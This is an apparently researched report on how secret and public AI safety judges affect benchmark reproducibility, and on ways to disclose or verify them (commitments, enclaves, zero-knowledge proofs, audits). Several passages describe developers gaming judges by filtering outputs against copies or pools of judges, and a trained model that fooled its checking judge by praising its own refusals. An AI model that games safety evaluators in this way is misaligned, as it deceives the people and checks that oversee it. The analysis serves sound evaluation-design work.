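Auditors seldom get that much. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations of AI models still rely on query access. The owner can also restrict an audit in other ways. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation still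 produced the best evidence about the agents' motives, so even a restricted private audit can be useful.

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and nonprofits. Unless a law gives third parties a right of access, the owner of a secret judge decides who may examine it, which questions they may ask and how much of the answers they may publish. Anyone with suitable hardware and some human labels can test a public judge without asking permission.

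## Whether others can repeat a secret judge's results

A judge's results are reproducible if another party, or the same party later, gets the same verdicts on the same outputs. This doesn't depend on whether the verdicts are accurate. A judge that passes every output is useless, but its results are perfectly reproducible. If the owner of an accurate judge deletes the only copy, nobody can repeat its results.

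Repeating a result can mean running the same judge again, grading the same outputs with a different judge, or comparing this year's scores with an earlier year's. If the judge is secret, only the evaluator can run it again.

### Running the same judge again

Evaluators usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero, but its verdicts can still change between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges from Google and Anthropic ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is the way cloud services process many requests together, but did not test this.

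A judge's total score changes much less between runs than its individual verdicts do. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran GPT-4.1 on 500 comparisons, and the total score moved by about one point although 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. If 5% of the verdicts on 12,000 outputs flip at random, with either direction equally likely, 600 verdicts change but the total typically moves by only about 25 outputs, or 0.2 percentage points.

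The judges in both studies graded quality, and a choice between two similar answers is probably less stable than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Still, a developer that disputes a single verdict should ask how often the judge repeats it. A few changed verdicts could also decide whether a model gets AILuminate's top grade, which allows only 12 unsafe verdicts in 12,000.

An evaluator can measure this noise without revealing its judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and publishing how often the verdicts change.

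### Using a different judge

An outsider who can't run the secret judge has to grade the outputs with another one, and the two scores will usually differ. If p is the true share of unsafe outputs, m the false-safe rate and f the false-unsafe rate, a judge will on average report an unsafe share of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term is the unsafe outputs that the judge catches, and the second is the safe outputs that it flags by mistake. The table applies this to a model that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time, using the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for three open judges on unedited answers:

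| Judge | m | f | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms | Reported unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.22 | 8.8% | 19.8% | 28.6% |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 9.8% | 10.8% | 20.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 14.0% |

The same model looks twice as dangerous under one judge as under another. ShieldGemma comes closest to the true 10%, but only because its false alarms partly offset the half of the unsafe answers it misses.

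A reader who knows m and f can recover the true share from the reported share, r:

p = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

Corrected for the judges' error rates, all three reported figures give 10%. A reader who knows neither error rate can't make this correction. A reported share of 20% would mean a true share of about 25% with ShieldGemma's error rates and about 9% with WildGuard's. With the HarmBench classifier's, it would mean roughly zero, since that judge would produce a figure of 22% even for a flawless model. An evaluator that hides its judge but publishes the judge's error rates therefore gives readers much of what they need.

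The correction's accuracy depends on the error rates, which come from just 100 examples, 50 of them safe. The HarmBench classifier flagged 11 of the 50 safe ones, so its real false-unsafe rate could plausibly be between 13% and 35%. If it were 18% instead of 22%, a reported unsafe rate of 28.6% would mean that about 15% of the answers were unsafe, rather than 10%.

The same judge model can give very different results depending on its prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 working prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to judge six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged unsafe ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or framing moved this share by up to 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1's share moved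 by only about 2 points.

The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under nearly every prompt, but some of those in between swapped places. One prompt gave GLM-5 an unsafe share of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (which was also one of the tested models) 5.8%. Another gave GLM-5 15.0% and Sonnet 16.8%. Changing the prompt also moved verdicts on copyright by almost 40 points but did not move verdicts on harassment at all. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was right.

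AILuminate's working prompts are secret, so an outsider who followed the public policy carefully, and even guessed the right models, could still get a very different total.

Other recent comparisons also find that verdicts differ between judges. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that verdicts from different safety judges are only moderately correlated, and warns against treating any one judge's rate as the truth. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), GPT-5 mini counted attacks as successful less often than GPT-5 nano did, by 6.8 percentage points on average and by 22 at most. Their verdicts differed on answers that contained the working structure of an attack without its harmful part. Switching judges did not change any of the paper's conclusions.

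In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), three models judged the same runs by AI agents and produced broadly the same ranking. All three put GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the more dangerous group, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 in the less dangerous one. Judges may agree most on extreme cases. In Owiredu-Ashley's *ADVERSA* (2026), a pilot of 15 conversations, its three judges all gave the maximum harm score to three of the four successful attacks.

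An outsider with a different judge can often confirm that one model is much safer than another. It is much harder to confirm a particular percentage, or which of two similarly safe models is safer, and a mismatch between the two judges' results wouldn't show which judge was wrong.

### Comparing results across years

A score can change from one year to the next because the tested model, the prompts or the judge changed. Old scores for a product may not describe the version now on sale. In its safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models, so they may differ from the ones it published when those models launched.

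The best-measured case of a changing judge is Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and researchers used it widely to grade language models. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had first scored by 2020. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

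Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had been running for only about six months. Thirteen scores changed, which led to 24 changes in the ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. HELM had scored each model when it joined, so its table mixed scores from different versions of the judge. The researchers found no announcement that explained the changes.

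Jigsaw published its definition of toxicity, but that wasn't enough to make the results of its Perspective API repeatable. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions for the people who labelled the API's training data didn't match the definition. The API also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Anyone who built a substitute from the published description would have got different scores.

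Jigsaw had good reason to retrain its judge, since new slurs appear and an old model misses them. But it gave users no way to choose an older version, so they could not tell whether a change in scores came from the texts or from the judge.

Soon nobody will be able to repeat these results. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which preserves the old scores but can't provide new ones for a model that comes out next year.

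Evaluators that build judges on proprietary language models run the same risk, even if they publish their rubrics in full. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded such models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the cloud platform during the study.

New versions can also differ greatly. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive Claude models review the same research papers. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of them worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released in September, rated only 12% worth accepting. Of the 22 papers that both versions reviewed, 15 went from accept to reject and none went the other way. Rerunning either version changed the result for only one paper. When both versions were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted,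 there was still a gap of 79 percentage points. The versions agreed fairly well on which papers were better, so most of the change was in how good a paper had to be for them to accept it.

Like a peer reviewer, a safety judge has to choose a cutoff, and a shift in its strictness would change every model's reported share of unsafe answers. The two tasks are otherwise very different, and a reviewer's standard for a good paper is much vaguer than a rubric for dangerous answers.

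Newer versions of a judge model aren't reliably stricter, or even better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient, and the new Gemma may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific explanation for each. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of one company's models. It adds that a score can also change because the code around a new judge parses its replies differently.

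*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether a model's name pointed to different versions over time by having 12 judges score the same 12 essays at the beginning, middle and end of data collection. It found no silent drift, but the check covered only that period.

If a judge's weights are public, anyone can keep an old version and use it to regrade saved outputs. An evaluator can do the same with a secret judge if it holds its own copy of the weights. If it rents the model from another company, it may become unable to repeat its own results. Outsiders can't tell how much this risk applies to MLCommons' unnamed jailbreak judge. MLCommons could say whether it holds a copy without naming the model.

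### Whether scores in one table are comparable

An evaluator can reply that buyers mainly want to compare models, and that a secret judge is fine for this if the same evaluator applies it unchanged to every model. According to the formula, if the error rates m and f are the same for every model, the reported gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). Apart from chance, the judge then ranks the models correctly as long as m + f is less than 1, but it understates the gaps between them. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.6 points with the HarmBench classifier's error rates and 4 points with ShieldGemma's.

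For this to work, every part of the judge that affects its verdicts has to stay fixed, including its prompt, thresholds and surrounding code, and outsiders need some proof that it did. If the evaluator changes the judge, it has to regrade the saved outputs of every model in the table or start a new table. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts each time a new model joins, and regrading everything if those scores have changed.

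Zhang and Yang propose a similar check, using about 200 verdicts on material from the same field, before an evaluator adopts a new version. If the new version is only stricter or more lenient, the evaluator can convert the old scores. If it ranks items differently, the evaluator has to regrade them. If it gives nearly everything the same score, as the new Mistral did, the evaluator shouldn't use it. The check needs no outside access, so keeping the judge secret doesn't justify skipping it.

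A fixed judge can still treat models unequally, as the HarmBench classifier would if one model wrote lists and another wrote stories. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models each give unsafe answers 50% of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge still rates 46% of the first model's answers unsafe and 60% of the second's, because it misses 24% of the first model's unsafe answers and flags 16% of its safe ones, but misses 10% and flags 30% for the second. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely as harmful behaviour, an error that was rare with other models.

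They recommend measuring the judge's error rates separately for each tested model. This would be expensive. MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark includes 39 text models. If each were unsafe 5% of the time, it would need 7,700 human labels by the earlier estimate, or about 300,000 in total. An evaluator could more realistically check a smaller sample from every model and label more answers from any model the judge seems to grade differently.

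## Ways to disclose some parts of a judge and hide others

An evaluator can publish some parts of a judge and hide others, publish everything after a delay, or keep the judge secret and prove facts about it. These arrangements differ in how well they prevent gaming, what outsiders can check or repeat, and whom outsiders still have to trust.

### Public design and private content

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to hide a benchmark's content and publish its design. The content is the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method of combining results into a score. The design is an account of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does.

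A judge counts as content under this definition because it decides whether an output passes. Evidence that its verdicts are right, such as its error rates, counts as design. The paper is less clear about the rubric. It lists scoring thresholds among the things to hide, but scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things to publish. The most sensible reading probably splits the rubric as MLCommons does. The policy document, which defines "unsafe", would count as design, and the working prompt, which is used to produce the verdicts, would count as content.

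By this standard, MLCommons hides the right parts of AILuminate's original judge but publishes too little evidence of its accuracy, because it describes the error rates without giving figures. The jailbreak judge meets the standard better because its error rates are public, though outsiders can't check them without the validation data.

Truong and colleagues offer two main precedents. The College Board keeps current questions confidential for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, but publishes the test's specifications and long-running studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on images that vendors never see, and often keeps the images secret afterwards. It publishes its protocols, the rates of false matches and missed matches, and analyses of demographic bias.

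These are good precedents for hiding prompts but weaker ones for hiding a judge. A multiple-choice answer is right if it matches the key, and NIST knows whose face is in each picture. Neither test has a scorer with blind spots that someone could learn to exploit. The SAT's optional essay, which most students could take until 2021, was more like a safety test because two readers graded it with a published rubric, though a student couldn't practise on those readers 12,000 times.

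With this arrangement, only the evaluator can reproduce a grade, and outsiders have to trust its figures for the judge's accuracy. Truong and colleagues think people trust NIST partly because it has no commercial stake in the results. An evaluator with developers among its members or sponsors can't rely on being trusted for that reason.

### An open judge for practice and a secret one for grading

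AILuminate already gives developers an open judge in its offline practice test and uses a secret judge for the official grade. Developers get detailed feedback, and outsiders can run the open judge on any outputs they can get.

How well this prevents gaming depends on how many mistakes the two judges share. In the earlier filter example, 100 unsafe answers out of 10,000 got past the developer's copy of the judge. If the developer had copied only the open judge, the secret judge would report the following, leaving false alarms aside:

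| Share of the 100 answers that also fool the secret judge | Answers it flags | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the judges' mistakes are unrelated) | 80 | 0.8% |
| 75% | 25 | 0.25% |
| 100% (the judges are the same) | 0 | 0% |

MLCommons may not be in the top row if its secret ensemble includes a modified copy of Llama Guard, the open practice judge.

Developers can also train a model with one judge and check it with another. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, this exposed much of the gaming, but the model that praised its own refusals also fooled the checking judge, gpt-oss-120b. The training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores, so the two judges were closely related. A second judge is a much better check if it comes from a different model family and was trained on different human labels.

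An evaluator with an open judge and a secret judge can also look for developers who have fitted a model to the open one. It runs both judges on the official outputs and counts the answers that the open judge passes and the secret judge flags. If one developer's model has far more of these than the others, human raters should read them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an unusual writing style, but the check takes very little work.

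### Publishing retired judges

Truong and colleagues warn that hiding test content isn't enough, and that evaluators have to keep rotating it, generating new items or limiting exposure. They add that several developers could pool their results to work out what a fixed hidden test contains. They are writing mostly about test questions, but a judge used for years gives away information in the same way.

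When an evaluator replaces its judge, it can publish the old one in full. Outsiders can then measure the judge's error rates and, if they have the outputs it graded, reproduce its grades. An evaluator that expects to publish its judge also has a reason to find embarrassing errors before anyone else does.

However, the retired judge may be a close stand-in for its successor. If both judges come from the same base model and fine-tuning data, a developer who filters with the old one could end up in the 75% row of the table above. Before publishing the old judge, the evaluator should tune some outputs to fool it and see how many also fool the new one. If most do, the evaluator should delay publication or build the new judge from a different base model or different fine-tuning data.

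Each change of judge also means regrading saved outputs to keep scores comparable. Late audits are less useful to buyers because a grade matters most in the months after a model's release, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time the judge is retired.

### Drawing from a public pool

An evaluator could instead publish a pool of judges and pick one at random for each test. Anyone could measure every judge's error rates in advance. Once the evaluator announced which judge it had drawn, anyone with the outputs could repeat the grading.

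Drawing a judge at random from a published pool gives weaker protection against gaming, because the developer has only a few possible judges to prepare for. The developer can also install the entire pool as a filter. Suppose there are eight judges, each of which flags 4% of safe answers, and the developer blocks any answer that at least one judge flags. The official result is then 0% unsafe whichever judge the evaluator draws. If the judges' mistakes were independent, hardly any unsafe answers would get through, but the product would refuse about 28% of safe ones. Customers would notice, but a benchmark that doesn't measure usefulness would not penalise the refusals. Real judges share many mistakes, so some unsafe answers would still reach users despite the perfect score.

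The draw itself also has to be fair. An evaluator that picks in private could redraw until it gets the judge that suits it. To prevent this, the evaluator and the developer can choose together. The evaluator secretly picks a number a from 0 to 7 and locks in its choice, the developer then announces a number b, and the judge is

(a + b) mod 8

which means the remainder after dividing by 8. If a is 6 and b is 5, the sum is 11 and they use judge number 3. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't steer the result. The scheme needs some way for the evaluator to lock in a without revealing it.

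### Committing to a judge in advance

Cryptographers do this with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. An evaluator can use one to lock in a single number or a whole judge:

1. The evaluator gathers everything that affects a verdict into a set of files, J: the weights, the rubric with its working prompt, the thresholds, the combining rule and the code that reads the judge's replies.
2. It picks a random number, r, of 256 bits.
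3. It computes c = H(r ‖ J), where ‖ means joining the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of 64 characters.
4. It publishes c, with the date, before the developer hands over its model.
5. After the test, or when the judge retires, it publishes r and J. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

Changing one threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 would give a completely different hash. To cheat, the evaluator would have to prepare two judges with the same hash. With the best known methods, this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, the number needed to try every 128-bit key.

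The random number stops outsiders from guessing what the evaluator committed to. Without it, if the evaluator committed to a threshold with only 101 possible values, anyone could hash them all in a fraction of a second and find the match. Someone who suspected that the judge was an unmodified public model could test that guess the same way.

The evaluator can also hash each part of the judge separately, using a different random number for each. It could then reveal the rubric immediately, the thresholds after the test, and the weights either two years later or only to an auditor.

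Opening the commitment proves that the evaluator fixed the judge before the test. It doesn't prove that the judge was accurate, since an evaluator can commit to a judge that passes everything, or that the evaluator graded with that judge. To check the grading, somebody has to run the revealed judge on the same outputs and compare the verdicts, so the evaluator should commit to the outputs and verdicts as well. The evaluator should also publish how often the judge's verdicts normally change between runs, because otherwise nobody can tell a few substituted verdicts from noise.

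An evaluator could abuse the scheme by publishing the hashes of ten judges and later opening only the one with the most convenient results, or by never opening any. Each test should therefore have exactly one hash, in a public record, with an opening date set in advance. An evaluator that rents its judge from another company can't hash the judge's weights, because it doesn't have them.

Committing to a threshold also has a drawback. Truong and colleagues draw on work by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston to distinguish a rule that is fixed but hidden from one that nobody has decided yet. A developer who knows that the evaluator has already set a threshold can try to guess it. Leaving the threshold undecided prevents this, but it lets the evaluator later choose one that favours a friend. A joint random draw avoids both problems, because the method is fixed in advance but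 the threshold isn't decided until the draw.

### Grading inside a secure enclave

Rerunning the judge to confirm that the evaluator used it requires showing it to somebody. A secure enclave might avoid this. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also has a secret key, built in at the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software the enclave is running. Outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates before they send the enclave any data. This is called attestation.

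In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind AI evaluations with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the software nonprofit OpenMined and the AI-auditing nonprofit AVERI. Until then, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, either the evaluator had to hand over its prompts or the developer had to hand over its weights. The pilot was meant to remove this trade-off. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods were especially poor at protecting the evaluator.

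The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), explains the procedure. One party rents the enclave, and both check the signed hash. Each uploads its code and confidential files, reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave then runs the test, releases the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. Either party may black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside.

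AVERI used PySyft to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AILuminate prompts from the reserve set, which no model had processed before. The Singapore institute ran a separate test with private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

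The pilot therefore protected the prompts, the responses and the tested model's weights, but it didn't protect a judge. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff evaluated them. Trask and colleagues don't describe any automated judge inside the enclave or report a score for the model.

A judge could in principle run in an enclave, because the design allows evaluators to hide their evaluation code. This would improve on a plain commitment. If the signed record included a hash of the judge, anyone could compare it with the hash the evaluator had published earlier and confirm that the evaluator graded with that judge, without seeing it. The developer would receive only a total. An enclave can't make the judge more accurate, though, and only people the evaluator admits can repeat the grading.

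Outsiders also have to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, outsiders had to trust Google for much of this, since it owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Gemini's code relied on proprietary components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it and accepted the test with that limitation. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source code.

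The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves, including the Intel type in the pilot. This casts doubt on the claim by Trask and colleagues that someone who physically inspected the memory couldn't recover the data. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider has. Google seems very unlikely to do this to see test prompts, but a smaller developer that hosted its own enclave would deserve less confidence.

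Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing overhead. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the human work of legal agreements and code review.

### Proving a verdict without showing the judge

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information that makes it true. For a judge, the statement could be "the judge with hash c returns 'safe' for this output", and the private information would be the judge's weights. Outsiders can check the proof without trusting the hardware that runs the judge.

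To produce the proof, the evaluator rewrites the judge's calculation as a long series of simple operations on whole numbers, mainly additions, multiplications and table look-ups. The proof system then tests these operations at randomly chosen points. If any step is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail, so the checker doesn't have to redo the whole calculation.

In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built such a system for reward models. They used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to generate and 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check. At those speeds, one machine like theirs would take one to four weeks to prove all 12,000 verdicts in a benchmark, and checking the proofs would take 6 to 17 hours.

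The evaluator could instead prove a random sample of its verdicts, provided it commits to every verdict before anyone draws the sample. If it had altered 1% of the verdicts, 300 proofs would catch at least one of them 95% of the time. But a dozen altered verdicts out of 12,000 could decide whether a model gets AILuminate's top grade, and 300 proofs would catch at least one of those only about a quarter of the time.

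Liao and colleagues also show that proving a calculation correct isn't enough. An ordinary proof still passed verification after they swapped details such as which request it belonged to. A dishonest evaluator could similarly attach a valid proof of "safe" to a different answer. Their system ties each proof to one request, one set of weights and one configuration, and it rejected every substitution they tried.

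Converting a model to whole numbers changes it slightly, and the converted models agreed with the originals on between 93.5% and 99% of comparisons. An evaluator should grade with the converted judge and measure that version's error rates. The auditor also sees some information about the weights. And if the evaluator publishes a proof for every verdict, it publishes every verdict too, which gives developers the detailed feedback that secrecy is meant to prevent. It would be better to show the proofs only to an auditor, or to prove only the total.

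Costs are falling. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September, said that proofs for the largest models still needed research and that the overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype with which a company can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only some of their weights for each token.)

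That is far too much for a guard model that has to answer while the user waits. It may be acceptable for a benchmark, because the judge grades only a few thousand short texts and the results aren't needed immediately. If grading a model normally cost $50, the proofs would raise the total to roughly $3,500 to $4,750. A system like FlashProve could also help evaluators that rent their judges. The company that owns the model could make the commitment and supply the proofs, so the evaluator could at least show that the judge hadn't changed.

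Liao and colleagues say they don't prove that a reward model is well trained or unbiased. But a proof can cover accuracy on particular examples. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows how to prove that a model with committed weights gets a claimed result on a stated set of texts. An evaluator could adapt this to prove that its hidden judge has a false-safe rate of 10% on a public set of human-labelled outputs, so readers wouldn't have to take the published error rates on trust.

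The weak point is the choice of examples. If the evaluator knows them beforehand, it can train the judge to get them right, and the proof will be valid but nearly worthless. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines similar gaps between what cryptographic certificates assume and what happens in practice, and aims for a certificate that a model can pass only if it has the certified property. For a judge, an outside group would have to collect and label fresh outputs after the evaluator had committed to the judge. Outsiders would then have to trust the labellers instead of the evaluator, which seems preferable.

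### Showing the judge to an auditor

Instead of using cryptography, an evaluator can let someone trustworthy inspect the judge. The US government did this with Skipjack, a secret cipher that the National Security Agency designed for encrypted telephones. In 1993 five outside experts examined it in confidence and reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. The government published the cipher in 1998. Within a day two Israeli cryptographers had an attack on 16 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, and within months they and a colleague had one on 31. Nobody has published a practical attack on all 32, so the reviewers' conclusion has held up, but people learned how small the safety margin was only after the cipher was published.

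Private access can change a reviewer's assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

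The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, was done on better terms. METR saw extensive non-public data besides the private report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

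The November terms would suit a judge well, though neither review was about one. The evaluator could keep the judge's weights and working prompt out of the published audit, and readers would know if the cuts affected the conclusions. The public would still have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, and couldn't repeat the work. Evaluators can reduce this problem by combining arrangements, such as having the auditor open a commitment in private to confirm that the judge being audited is the one the evaluator fixed before the test.

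| Arrangement | Protection against gaming | Who can check accuracy | Who can repeat a grade | Whom outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public design, private content | Good while the judge stays secret | Nobody outside | The evaluator | The evaluator |
| Open practice judge, secret official judge | Depends on how many mistakes they share | Anyone, for the open judge | Anyone, approximately | The evaluator, for the official grade |
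| Publishing retired judges | Depends on how different the successor is | Anyone, after a delay | Anyone with the outputs, after a delay | The evaluator, until publication |
| Random draw from a public pool | Weak if outputs fool most of the pool | Anyone | Anyone with the outputs | Nobody, for the choice of judge, if the draw is joint |
| Commitment | Unchanged until the evaluator opens it | Whoever sees the opened judge | Whoever sees the opened judge and the outputs | The evaluator, until then |
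| Judge in an enclave | Good, since the developer sees only a total | Nobody outside, without a separate test | Whoever the evaluator admits | The chip maker and the cloud provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Good if the verdicts stay private | Anyone, on a labelled set | Nobody needs to, for proven verdicts | Whoever chose and labelled the set |
| Confidential audit | Good if the auditor doesn't leak | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |

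### Whether any rule requires disclosure

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. There is no penalty for missing that deadline, Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

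These auditors will need to examine judges to do their job properly, because many of the safety results a company can show them come from AI judges. The company is both developer and evaluator, so it already has access to its judge, and hiding the judge from the auditor wouldn't stop the company from gaming it. Whether the auditors get access will presumably depend on their contracts.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a legal requirement. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document how they evaluated them, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish it. An official could reasonably ask which judge produced a result and how often it was wrong. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers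 to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither law mentions judge models, and both apply to developers, so they don't oblige an independent evaluator such as MLCommons to disclose anything about its judge.

ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry, advises evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to give enough information for people to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly. The document is part of a best-practice series by an international network of government AI bodies. A government that buys AI systems could go further in its contracts, for instance by accepting only grades from judges that the evaluator had committed to before the test.
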